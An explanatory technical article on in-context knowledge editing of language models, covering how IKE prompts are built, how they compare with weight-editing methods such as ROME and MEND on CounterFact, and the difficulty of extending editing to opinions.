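# In-context knowledge editing (IKE) and its limits for changing the opinions a language model expresses

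## What it means to edit a model through its context

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) changes a language model's answers on one subject by adding text to its input, without changing the model itself. Zheng, Li and colleagues proposed it in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) as a way to correct false or outdated facts. Other researchers soon tried it on opinions, aiming to make a model discuss a topic in a way that reflects a chosen personality trait.

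A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces sentences by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that are learned in training and normally don't change afterward. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, which includes the question and anything the user or the company running the model has placed before it.

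A model trained on text from Barack Obama's time in office will probably complete "The president of the US is" with "Obama". Zheng and colleagues use this as an example of a fact to edit, changing the answer to Joe Biden. *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version, changing the answer from Biden to Donald Trump. Such an edit can be made either by altering the model's weights or by writing the new fact into the prompt, ahead of the question.

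The second remedy relies on in-context learning, the ability of large language models to learn a task or a piece of information from the prompt without any change to their weights. A typical prompt contains a few sentences, each labeled with its sentiment, followed by an unlabeled sentence for the model to label. An IKE prompt similarly contains the new fact and a set of demonstrations, which are worked examples that show the model when to copy a new fact, when to apply it to a reworded question, and when to ignore it. A bare-prompt edit gives the new fact or instruction without demonstrations.

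### What an edit should change and what it should leave

IKE is a form of model editing, which means making a targeted change to a model's answers on one subject while leaving its other answers unchanged. The edit scope is the set of questions whose answers should change. For the president edit, "Who is the president of the US?" is inside the scope and "Who is the president of Russia?" is outside it. Rewordings of the edited question are easier to handle than facts that follow from the edit. Qi and colleagues point out that changing the president from Biden to Trump should also change the first lady from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, even though the edit doesn't mention the first lady.

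Researchers score an edit on efficacy, which is success on the edited question; generalisation, which is success on rewordings of that question; and specificity, which is leaving answers to questions outside the edit's scope unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a test set that measures all three and that Zheng and colleagues reused. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a fact with a false one, so the model is unlikely to have learned the wanted answer in training. One record changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The reworded prompt begins "Danielle Darrieux, a native", and the neighbouring questions, whose answers must stay the same, include one about the native language of Montesquieu, who also spoke French.

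The neighbours matter because they reveal the damage an edit does. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 model, on such facts, it preferred the new answer on the edited question every time and on rewordings in 96.6% of cases. But on the neighbours it preferred the true answer in only 10.3% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. The model had learned, roughly, that everybody speaks English. Meng and colleagues also used an older test set, which draws its unrelated questions from a very wide pool of facts. Specificity there was between 23% and 25% for every editor, so it hardly distinguished careful editors from careless ones.

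Zheng and colleagues state the goal in terms of probabilities. P(y | x) is the probability that the unedited model assigns to answer y after question x. An IKE edit replaces this with P(y | x, f, C), where f is the new fact and C is the set of demonstrations. For a question inside the edit's scope, the new answer should get as high a probability as possible. For a question outside it, P(y | x, f, C) should stay as close as possible to P(y | x). Both expressions use the same P because IKE adds text to the input without changing the model. Editing the weights changes the model but not the input, so the result is written P′(y | x).

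### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

IKE has four main alternatives. Fine-tuning continues training on the new fact, but Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that it tends to overfit when given a single example. Their own method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which training would push the weights) into a more targeted change. ROME, developed by Meng and colleagues, edits one fact at a time by making a simple rank-one change to the weights of a single layer. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a new question falls within the scope of one. If it does, SERAC sends the question to a second model trained to answer in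 line with the edit.

Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME all need access to the weights, which the owner of a commercial model often keeps private. A prompt edit requires only the ability to send the model text, and one of Zheng and colleagues' arguments for IKE was that it can therefore work on a model that users reach only as a service.

A change to the weights lasts until someone changes them again, and it affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. A prompt edit works only while its text precedes the question, so the user has to supply it every time. Qi and colleagues count this as a drawback because the prompt grows longer, more expensive and more likely to contain conflicts as facts accumulate. However, undoing the edit only requires deleting the text.

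Zheng and colleagues favour the prompt because it requires no gradients, though they concede that the longer input adds computation. Which method takes less time overall depends on how often people ask the question. Weight editing takes most of its time up front. MEND's auxiliary networks train in under a day on one graphics processor. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND then makes 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME takes 12.3 hours, or about four seconds an edit. IKE needs little preparation beyond finding the demonstrations, but it adds time to every query. In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. The IKE prompt, with its 32 demonstrations, ran to about 959 tokens and a query took 0.17 seconds, against 58 tokens and 0.03 seconds for their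 own shortened version. The comparison with ROME is rough because the models differ, and probably the hardware too, but at an extra 0.14 seconds a query, IKE would take more time than one ROME edit after about thirty queries.

A prompt edit also works only if the model uses the text, and models do not always. Mitchell and colleagues raised this problem in the SERAC paper, citing earlier work in which models' predictions did not follow the prompt.

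Much of the work on editing opinions used GPT-J or Llama-2. GPT-J has 6 billion weights and only continues text. Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, has at least 7 billion weights and also comes in a chat version tuned to follow instructions. Both are old by the standards of 2026, so results on them may not apply to newer models.

### Opinions as targets

A checker can verify the president edit by looking for the string "Joe Biden", but an opinion about bananas has no single right answer to look for. Mitchell and colleagues faced this problem in an early test of opinion editing with SERAC. The edit was an instruction such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", and the model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million weights. The model could satisfy the instruction by replying that bananas are too sweet or that it is allergic to them. Mitchell and colleagues dropped exact matching for this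 test because there was no unique correct response.

Deciding the scope of an edit is the worse problem. If the president changes, so does the first lady, and anyone can check who she is, but the consequences of an opinion are much less settled. If an edit makes a model favourable to vaccines, should it also make the model favourable to compulsory vaccination, or to the companies that make vaccines? Sensible people could disagree, and then nobody can mark the model's answer right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. For opinions, they count questions about the named topic as inside the scope and questions about any other topic as outside it. This rule makes the test possible to run but avoids the hard cases in between. PersonalityEdit, a test set whose target is a personality trait that should influence the opinion, has both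 problems.

An expressed opinion is a view that appears in a model's output, whether or not the model holds it. In-context editing gives a particular reason not to assume that the model holds the view, because the weights don't change and removing the added text restores the model's original behavior.

BlenderBot's replies show the gap without any theory. Before the edit, four sampled answers about vaccines ranged from distrust, through grudging tolerance, to the claim that they are "a dangerous disease". After an edit towards the positive, one answer began "i've been vaccinating my kids since they were little". A chatbot has no kids. (SERAC sends such questions to its second model, so the two sets of answers do not even come from the same network.)

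Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably show why it gave an edited answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, stress that a model's explanation can be plausible without reflecting the process that produced the answer. The seven metrics they tested for telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones often did no better than chance. Tests on edited output also cannot settle the separate question of whether models have beliefs at all.

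### Scoring probabilities and judging text

An experimenter can check an edit without having the model write anything, by computing the probability it assigns to a fixed text. For facts, Meng and colleagues' efficacy score is the share of cases in which the new answer gets a higher probability than the old one. This check takes little compute and is repeatable, but it compares only two strings, and the model may give most of its probability to a third. GPT-J also scores about 16% before any edit, because it already gives the new, false answer a higher probability in that share of cases.

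For opinions, the fixed texts are whole replies prepared in advance. Mitchell and colleagues had a larger chatbot write positive and negative replies on each topic and sorted them with a sentiment classifier. Let l⁺ be the average log-probability per token that the edited model gives to replies with the wanted sentiment, and l⁻ the same average for replies with the unwanted sentiment. The sentiment score is σ(l⁺ − l⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The score is 0.5 when l⁺ and l⁻ are equal, and 0.73 when l⁺ is higher by 1. Mitchell and colleagues then multiply this score by a second factor, which drops below 1 if the edit has made the wanted replies less probable than they were in the unedited model. This lowers the score of an edit that moves the model off topic.

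SERAC reached 0.991 on this measure. Putting the instruction into BlenderBot's own prompt, in effect a bare-prompt edit of an opinion, scored 0.506, which is no better than chance. However, the BlenderBot model tested was less than a sixtieth the size of GPT-J.

The alternative is to have human readers or a classifier judge text the model writes. This is closer to what a user sees, and it catches failures that the first kind of score misses. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-J with perfect efficacy fell from 621.8 to 387.8 on Meng and colleagues' measure of fluency, which drops when text becomes repetitive. In a separate comparison over 50 edits, fifteen volunteers read text from ROME and from a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic measure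 did not detect.

When a classifier judges sampled replies, the results depend partly on the classifier, which makes errors, and on which replies are sampled, since one can differ from the next. This measure can also disagree with one that compares the probabilities of prepared replies. After an edit, a prepared reply can be far more probable than its opposite and still be something the model would hardly ever write.

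### Names that look alike

Strictly, IKE is the method of Zheng and colleagues, which includes demonstrations. They call the version without demonstrations PROMPT. Zaman and Srivastava use "ICE", short for in-context editing, for much the same thing as PROMPT. Their prompt contains an instruction to acknowledge and use the new facts, the fact itself, and the question, but no worked examples. Results for "ICE" therefore often come from edits made without demonstrations, and those results don't show what demonstrations add.

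Qi and colleagues chose the same three letters for a method of a different kind. Their Consistent In-Context Editing starts from a context, for instance a sentence stating that Trump is president, and looks at the probabilities that the model gives with this context in place. It then trains the weights towards giving the same probabilities without it. The quantity to minimise is

L = L_FT + λ · KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) )

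where L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new answer, KL measures how far apart the model's outputs for question q lie with and without context c, and λ sets the balance between the two. After training the context can go and the edit should remain, so this is a way of editing weights, with the access requirements and the permanence that go with that.

The abbreviation ES is also ambiguous. It stands for efficacy score, the comparison of two strings, in the papers on ROME and IKE, and for edit success in the papers on MEND and SERAC. For opinions, edit success is the sentiment score multiplied by the topic factor.

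## How the IKE prompt is built

An IKE prompt consists of a set of demonstrations, which make up most of its length, followed by the new fact and then the question. Zheng and colleagues take the demonstrations from a collection of other edits that comes with the right answers. In their main experiments, they used CounterFact, setting aside its first 2,000 records as test edits and drawing demonstrations from the remaining 19,919.

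### From a new fact to a finished prompt

Write the new fact as f = (x\*, y\*), where x\* is an unfinished sentence and y\* is the answer it should now get. The old answer is yᵒ. In the Darrieux record, x\* is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", y\* is "English" and yᵒ is "French". IKE then builds the prompt in five steps:

1. Encode x\*, yᵒ and y\* together as a vector (a list of numbers), using a sentence encoder, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Zheng and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder with about 20 million weights.
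2. Compare this vector with the vector of every record in the training set by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and keep the k records that score highest.
3. Turn each of these records into one demonstration, made up of its own new fact fᵢ, a prompt xᵢ and the right answer yᵢ.
4. Put the demonstrations in order of similarity, with the most similar one last.
5. Add the real new fact f and the real question x in the same format, and leave the answer for the model to fill in.

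The result looks like this:

```
New Fact: f₁   Prompt: x₁ y₁
New Fact: f₂   Prompt: x₂ y₂
...
New Fact: fₖ   Prompt: xₖ yₖ
New Fact: f    Prompt: x
```

Zheng and colleagues set k to 32 for models that can take in 2,048 tokens, such as GPT-J, and to 16 for models limited to 1,024.

The search in step 2 depends only on the new fact, so IKE needs to search only once per edit. The prompt contains the same demonstrations whether a user asks about Darrieux or Montesquieu. For the Darrieux edit, the nearest records are likely to be other changes to somebody's mother tongue. Choosing similar records mattered a good deal for specificity, while the ordering in step 4 made almost no difference.

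### Copy, update and retain

Each demonstration has one of three forms. Zheng and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that changes what the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays from opera to jazz. All three examples open with the new fact, "What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play jazz," and differ in what follows it.

| Type | Prompt | What the example shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | Repeat the new answer when the question repeats the fact | jazz |
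| Update | Sylvano Bussotti performs | Give the new answer when the wording changes | jazz |
| Retain | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | Ignore the new fact when the question is about something else | violin |

In symbols, a copy demonstration has xᵢ = xᵢ\* and yᵢ = yᵢ\*. An update demonstration takes xᵢ from the rest of the edit scope and keeps yᵢ = yᵢ\*. A retain demonstration takes xᵢ from outside the scope and gives that question's original answer. (The violin is a slip or a simplification. It isn't a genre, and a neighbouring question in CounterFact shares the edited record's old answer, which here would be opera.)

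The table shows one record in all three forms for comparison, but in a real prompt each retrieved record supplies only one demonstration. The ratio of copy to update to retain is 1:3:4, so a prompt with 32 demonstrations has 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain. Zheng and colleagues chose the ratio by hand after seeing how much damage leaving out each type did. They also fixed the order of the types in advance, spreading each type as evenly as possible through the prompt.

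With this ratio, the new answer is right in exactly half of the demonstrations. A model that always copied the answer from the line above would get all the copy and update examples right and all the retain examples wrong. To fit every example, its answers must depend on how the question relates to the new fact.

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the copy type of demonstration as a restatement of the fact being edited. In Zheng and colleagues' earlier method, however, the demonstrations come from other records, and the fact being edited appears only once, at the end. The demonstrations therefore don't work by repeating that fact.

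### How the model finds the edit scope

IKE's objective is to make P(y\* | x, f, C) high for inputs inside the edit scope and keep P(y | x, f, C) close to P(y | x) for inputs outside it. Zheng and colleagues try to meet this objective through the choice, form and proportions of the demonstrations, without training anything on it.

The prompt doesn't specify which case applies, so the language model has to infer from the examples, while producing its answer, whether the new fact bears on the question. SERAC uses a separate classifier for this. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of an edit and a question, labelled 1 for questions inside the edit's scope and 0 for questions outside it, and trained the model that answers separately. An engineer can therefore inspect the classifier's output for a given question or make the classifier stricter. IKE has no separate scope score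 to inspect or adjust. If the edited model says that Montesquieu's native language was English, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model wrongly applied the edit or was already unreliable on that fact.

The demonstrations also give a narrow picture of scope. In CounterFact, the neighbouring questions have the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject. A model could therefore fit every demonstration with a crude rule: use the new answer if the question names the same person, and otherwise ignore it. This rule would handle Darrieux and Montesquieu correctly. It would fail on a question about Darrieux's place of birth, which has the same subject but is out of scope. It would also fail on a question about the first lady after an edit that changes the president, which is about a different person but is in scope. The demonstrations don't establish whether models actually use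 this rule.

### Training a retriever to choose the demonstrations

IKE uses the same number and mix of demonstrations for every edit. Nafee and colleagues argue that easy edits need fewer, and that surplus retain demonstrations can push the model back towards its old answer. Their method, DR-IKE, keeps the copy and update demonstrations fixed and trains a small retriever to score the retain ones, without changing the language model's weights. Only retain demonstrations that score above a learned threshold enter the prompt. During training, DR-IKE adds retain demonstrations one at a time and runs the language model after each addition. The retriever gets a reward of +1 if the model gives the new answer and −1 if it doesn't.

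This reward covers only part of the objective, since a retain demonstration earns nothing for protecting a neighbouring fact. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that DR-IKE ends up discarding the retain demonstrations. Their own method, MO-IKE, trains on

r = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

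where R is 1 if the edit succeeds, C₁ is 1 if the model fails on a rewording, and C₂ is 1 if it gets a neighbouring fact wrong. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The retriever picks from all three types and also decides their order and when to stop. This comes much closer to the aim that Zheng and colleagues stated but did not train on.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the edit changes the language of Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. With a fixed IKE prompt, the model still answered Russian. With DR-IKE, which had dropped every retain demonstration, it answered French, but it also answered French for Vladimir Smirnov, whose language should have stayed Russian. With MO-IKE, it got both right. The example illustrates the conflict between changing one fact and preserving others, but it is not a fair test of the original IKE method. The prompt labelled IKE groups its demonstrations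 by type, whereas Zheng and colleagues spread the types out. Its retain demonstrations also give Russian as the language of two Frenchmen, Roger Vitrac and Christophe Moreau, although retain demonstrations are supposed to leave the original answer unchanged.

### Limits of the design

An IKE edit lasts only while its text is in the prompt, because IKE doesn't change the model's weights. The documentation for the IKE function in EasyEdit, a library of editing methods from the research group ZJUNLP, can obscure this because it lists the function's result as "model weights after editing" (ZJUNLP, *IKE*).

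The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits the number of edits. Youssef and colleagues counted roughly 959 tokens for an IKE prompt on Qwen2.5-7B. One prompt of that length would fill nearly half of GPT-J's 2,048-token window, and two would leave room for little more than a short question. A 128,000-token window could hold about 130. Several facts could perhaps share one set of demonstrations, but the search picks demonstrations to suit a single fact, so they would fit less well as facts were added.

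The extra tokens also slow down every query. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, Nafee and colleagues measured 6.52 seconds per query for IKE and 1.99 seconds for a short prefix beginning "Imagine that". Both times are far longer than those Youssef and colleagues reported, probably because of differences in hardware and software, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute times. Some of this delay is avoidable, because the demonstrations and the new fact come before the question and stay the same for a given edit. A system could process them once, store the intermediate results and reuse them, although the stored text would still take up space in the context window.

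IKE needs a labelled training set of other edits, whereas a bare-prompt edit needs only the new fact. Each edit in the set must come with a rewording for the update type and a neighbouring question with its true answer for the retain type. CounterFact supplies both. Nafee and colleagues warn that their method, which uses the same kind of training set, may do worse where similar examples are scarce. They measured an average similarity to the nearest records of 0.57 in CounterFact and 0.40 in zsRE, an older set of questions and answers. IKE's edit success was 76% on CounterFact and 30% on zsRE. The gap may have other causes, since Wang and colleagues got 64% for IKE on zsRE in a different set-up.

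To use IKE on opinions, someone must first write this training set and decide which questions an edited opinion should affect. When the scope of an edit is unclear, they must still choose which examples to label "update" and which to label "retain".

The test questions also come from CounterFact, in the same format as the demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues accept that real questions will vary more. In 100 cases, they replaced the one-line fact with a longer Wikipedia passage altered to contain the new answer. IKE then scored 75 on the edited questions and 73 on the neighbouring ones, while a bare-prompt edit scored 65 and 64. The demonstrations still helped, but IKE, which had succeeded every time with one-line facts, now failed in a quarter of cases.

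### Keeping the edits in an external memory

To get around the limit on prompt length, Zheng and colleagues propose storing the edits in a memory outside the prompt. For each question, a retriever searches the memory for relevant facts, and IKE builds a prompt with only those facts and their demonstrations. If the retriever finds none, the model receives the question alone. They borrow the idea from SERAC and describe it but don't test it.

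This would remove the cap on the number of stored edits and avoid adding tokens to unrelated questions. It would also change how the method handles scope, because the retriever would first determine whether an edit applies, and the demonstrations would matter only for the questions it lets through. If the retriever fails to match a reworded question to its edit, the prompt won't include the new fact.

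In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present LightEdit, a later system along these lines. They built it partly because they suspected that IKE's editing prompts could harm a model's general performance. LightEdit stores each edit as a sentence and retrieves the closest candidates for a question. A trained classifier then reads the question together with each candidate and keeps those with a probability of relevance above 0.5. If none passes, the unedited model answers. To make the model accept the new fact, LightEdit lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer instead of relying on demonstrations. This requires access to the model's output probabilities as well as its text.

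With a memory attached, IKE resembles retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to a prompt. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since retrieval-augmented generation supplements what a model knows, while IKE overrides one fact and protects the rest. They tested an unmodified retriever, trained for ordinary question answering, on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B. The edit succeeded in 83% of cases, but neighbouring facts survived in only 8%, against 60% with MO-IKE. Because the retriever had never been trained for this task, the low figure is weak evidence of what a suitable one could do.

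It is also hard to tell from the usual tests how well a memory rejects irrelevant edits. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tried every available action, including leaving the question to the unedited model, on 1,689 questions from three test sets. Using the unedited model was never the only action that worked, because every question asked for an edited answer. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the memory for half of the questions, choosing the best action for each question gained 4.2 percentage points over a fixed rule. CounterFact's neighbouring questions do require the model to ignore an edit, but the 1,689 questions did not include them, so Singh goes too far in concluding that current benchmarks cannot measure the decision to use or ignore an edit.

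## Tests on facts: success, side effects and forgetting

Most of the evidence that IKE can change facts comes from CounterFact. For each of their 2,000 test edits, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the new answer, y\*, and the old one, yᵒ. On the edited question and its rewordings, the edit succeeds if P(y\*) > P(yᵒ). On a neighbouring question, whose true answer is yᵒ, it succeeds if P(yᵒ) > P(y\*). The efficacy score E, the paraphrase score P and the neighbourhood score N are the percentages of successes on the three kinds of question. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

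S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N)

The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest of the three scores, so perfect efficacy can't make up for damage to neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning, for example, scored 99.9, 96.4 and 11.9 on GPT-J, which gives an ordinary average of 69.4 but a harmonic mean of 28.7.

### IKE against the weight editors

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
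|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, bare-prompt edit | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| OPT-175B, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 18.7 |
| OPT-175B, bare-prompt edit | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
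| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

On GPT-J, IKE came close to ROME but did not beat it on any of the three scores. IKE did better on OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Meta with 175 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues judged that ROME would take too much computation at that size, so they compared IKE only with the bare prompt there.

With the bare prompt, the model already gives the edited answer almost every time, since that answer appears in the text just above the question. The demonstrations mostly help by keeping the edit from changing answers about neighbouring facts. They doubled the neighbourhood score on GPT-J and raised it by more than 50 points on OPT-175B. With only the bare prompt, OPT-175B did slightly worse on neighbouring facts than GPT-J, so using a larger model did not solve the problem by itself.

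Zheng and colleagues also claim a gain of 30 points in specificity over ROME, which seems at odds with scores of 77.0 and 78.5. The claim rests on a second measure, the average margin P(yᵒ) − P(y\*) on neighbouring questions. That margin was 35.2 percentage points for IKE, 5.0 for ROME and 7.4 for the unedited model. IKE therefore greatly increased the margin in favour of the true answers. If the aim is to leave those answers unchanged, ROME came closer by this measure.

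This is probably because the prompt helps the model answer the neighbouring questions. Youssef and colleagues print a full IKE prompt for an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Two of its retain demonstrations give Montesquieu's native language as French, and most of the others also end in "French". CounterFact tests this edit by asking for Montesquieu's native language. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but some overlap is to be expected, because the search for demonstrations favours records with a similar relation and old answer, and neighbouring questions share both with the edited fact. Where there is overlap, the neighbourhood score partly measures whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

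Zheng and colleagues also ran IKE on other models. The neighbourhood score rose from 72.0 on GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to 79.8 on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and 85.1 on OPT-175B. The 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama-2 scored 95.7 on rewordings and 83.7 on neighbours. Its neighbourhood score was higher than that of GPT-J, which is about the same size. They don't give Llama-2's neighbourhood score before editing, so the 83.7 could be a small drop from a high starting point or almost no drop.

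### What each kind of demonstration contributes

To find out which parts of the prompt do the work, Zheng and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time on GPT-J.

| Prompt | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| 16 demonstrations | 100 | 91.7 | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| 4 demonstrations | 99.6 | 83.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
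| Random selection | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| Random order | 100 | 95.4 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| No copy demonstrations | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 | 88.6 |
| No update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| No retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 | 28.0 |

Without retain demonstrations, the neighbourhood score falls from 77.0 to 11.5, which is much worse than the bare prompt's 37.9 and about as bad as fine-tuning. If every example ends by repeating the new answer, the model repeats it whatever the question. Without update demonstrations, the neighbourhood score matches the unedited model's, but the paraphrase score drops to 73.8, well below the bare prompt's 91.0. A badly balanced set of examples can therefore be worse than none. The copy demonstrations hardly matter, presumably because a language model readily repeats text from its prompt without being shown how.

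Just four demonstrations raise the neighbourhood score from 37.9 to 67.5, but IKE needs about 16 to match the bare prompt on rewordings.

When the demonstrations are selected at random, the neighbourhood score falls to 45.0, only seven points above a prompt with no demonstrations, even though the prompt keeps its usual form. GPT-J seems to need examples close to the question. If it were learning a general rule for telling relevant questions from irrelevant ones, examples about football clubs should work nearly as well as examples about mother tongues. The result fits the suspicion that the retain demonstrations work partly by supplying the neighbours' answers.

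### Over-editing on the same subject

CounterFact's neighbouring questions keep the relation and change the subject. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a test that keeps the subject and changes the relation, adapted from contrastive knowledge assessment, an earlier check on whether a model really knows a fact. For Darrieux, it measures how probable "English" becomes after a sentence about something other than her mother tongue. With s\* as the subject, r\* as the edited relation and r′ as one of a set of similar but unrelated relations, the score is

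P(y\* | s\*, r\*) / average over r′ of P(y\* | s\*, r′)

A score of 1 means the new answer is as probable in the wrong place as in the right one. The average score was 1.7 for ROME, 1.8 for fine-tuning, 2.1 for IKE and 2.3 for the bare prompt. The share of edits scoring below 1.1 was 24.1% for ROME and 19.5% for fine-tuning, compared with 1.7% for IKE and 1.0% for the bare prompt.

Both prompt methods did better than both weight editors. But the demonstrations brought no clear gain here, and the bare prompt had the higher average score. This is roughly what one would expect, since none of the retain demonstrations covers a different fact about the same person.

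The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Taken literally, a score of 2.1 means the new answer was still nearly half as probable where it didn't belong, which seems too high. Zheng and colleagues explain the threshold in terms of perplexity, a rescaled form of probability, so the scores are safer for ranking the methods than for measuring how much damage each one did.

### What forgetting means when the weights stay the same

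Another test measures how much probability the model still gives the old answer to the edited question. Zheng and colleagues count a fact as forgotten when the edit removes more than half of that probability. By this rule, the model forgot 99.3% of the facts with ROME, 94.1% with fine-tuning, 64.1% with the bare prompt and 50.5% with IKE. The old answers had little probability before the edit. ROME lowered it by 7.7 percentage points on average and left almost none, so it must have started at around 8%. IKE lowered it by 6.1 points.

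"Forgetting" has roughly its ordinary sense for a weight edit, because the model can no longer produce the old fact, and changing the text around the question won't bring it back unless some trace survives in the weights. A prompt edit leaves the old fact intact, and deleting the added text brings it back. It is therefore a stretch to call IKE's 50.5% forgetting, since it measures how often the prompt strongly suppresses the old answer while the prompt is present.

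A low rate is not always good either. If the old answer was false, suppressing it is the purpose of the edit, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The stored knowledge that makes a prompt edit easy to undo can also interfere with the edit. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) uses edits of this kind to measure how faithfully a model follows its context, because knowledge stored in the weights may conflict with the new fact while the model reasons. In tests on the chat version of Llama-2, it reports that methods for making a model more factual can make it less faithful to the context.

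But when a fact changes over time, the model should keep the old answer as well as the new one. Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2019 and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020, and an edit for the second year shouldn't erase the first. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,067 dated facts about people's sports teams, positions and employers. They inserted each person's facts in date order, then asked the model about the oldest. The memorisation ratio is the probability of the oldest answer after all the edits, divided by its probability just after its own edit. It was 88.0% for IKE and 0.08% for ROME.

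The gap is very large, but the tasks differed. With IKE, the sentences about 2019 and 2020 were both in the prompt when the question came, and the model only had to pick the one with the right date. ROME had to fit both facts into the weights, where Zheng and colleagues suspect that the later edit overwrote the earlier one. This is a practical advantage for IKE, but it doesn't show what happens to facts the model learned in training, because both dated facts were edits.

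### Longer facts and more of them

When Zheng and colleagues used longer Wikipedia passages as the new facts, IKE scored 75 on the edited questions and 73 on their neighbours. Its lead over the bare prompt on neighbours was only nine points, down from 39 with one-line facts. With 100 cases, some of that nine-point lead could be due to chance. Most of the narrowing came from the bare prompt, whose neighbourhood score rose from 37.9 to 64, perhaps because a long passage makes the model less likely to repeat one particular word. The problem the demonstrations solve may be worst when the fact is one short line.

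In-context editing also gets worse as the number of edits grows. *EVEDIT* (2024), which uses edits that describe events, found that in-context learning did best with few edits. Its performance dropped significantly with more edits, and at 59 it fell behind the paper's own method, which fine-tunes the model on questions and answers that the model itself generates about the edits.

### Persuasion tokens

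The IKE prompt is long, so Youssef and colleagues tried to get its effect without the demonstrations. They place the new fact between special markers, called persuasion tokens, and train only the embeddings of these markers, the vectors that represent them inside the model. For the edited question and its rewordings, training pushes the model's output towards what it would give with the full IKE prompt. For neighbouring questions, training pushes the output towards that of the unedited model. This trains for specificity directly, whereas IKE relies only on its examples to achieve it.

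They used 800 CounterFact records for training and 1,000 for testing. IKE and the persuasion tokens both scored at least 99.9 on the edited questions and at least 97 on rewordings, so the neighbourhood scores tell most of the story:

| Model | Unedited | Bare prompt | IKE | Persuasion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.4 | 49.4 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
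| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8 | 38.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 |

These figures extend the 2023 result to models from 2024. IKE still edits almost perfectly and lowers scores on neighbouring facts by 5 to 12 points. The persuasion tokens reduce that drop to about two points or less.

The published scores slightly overstate how well the method works. Youssef and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and ten markers on each side of the fact, and their main results take the best value of each score separately. On GPT-J, the best paraphrase score came from three markers and the best neighbourhood score from ten. The conclusion still holds, because on every model at least one number of markers beats IKE overall. But on Qwen2.5-14B, three or five markers did worse than IKE, and anyone using the method would have to pick a number without seeing the test results.

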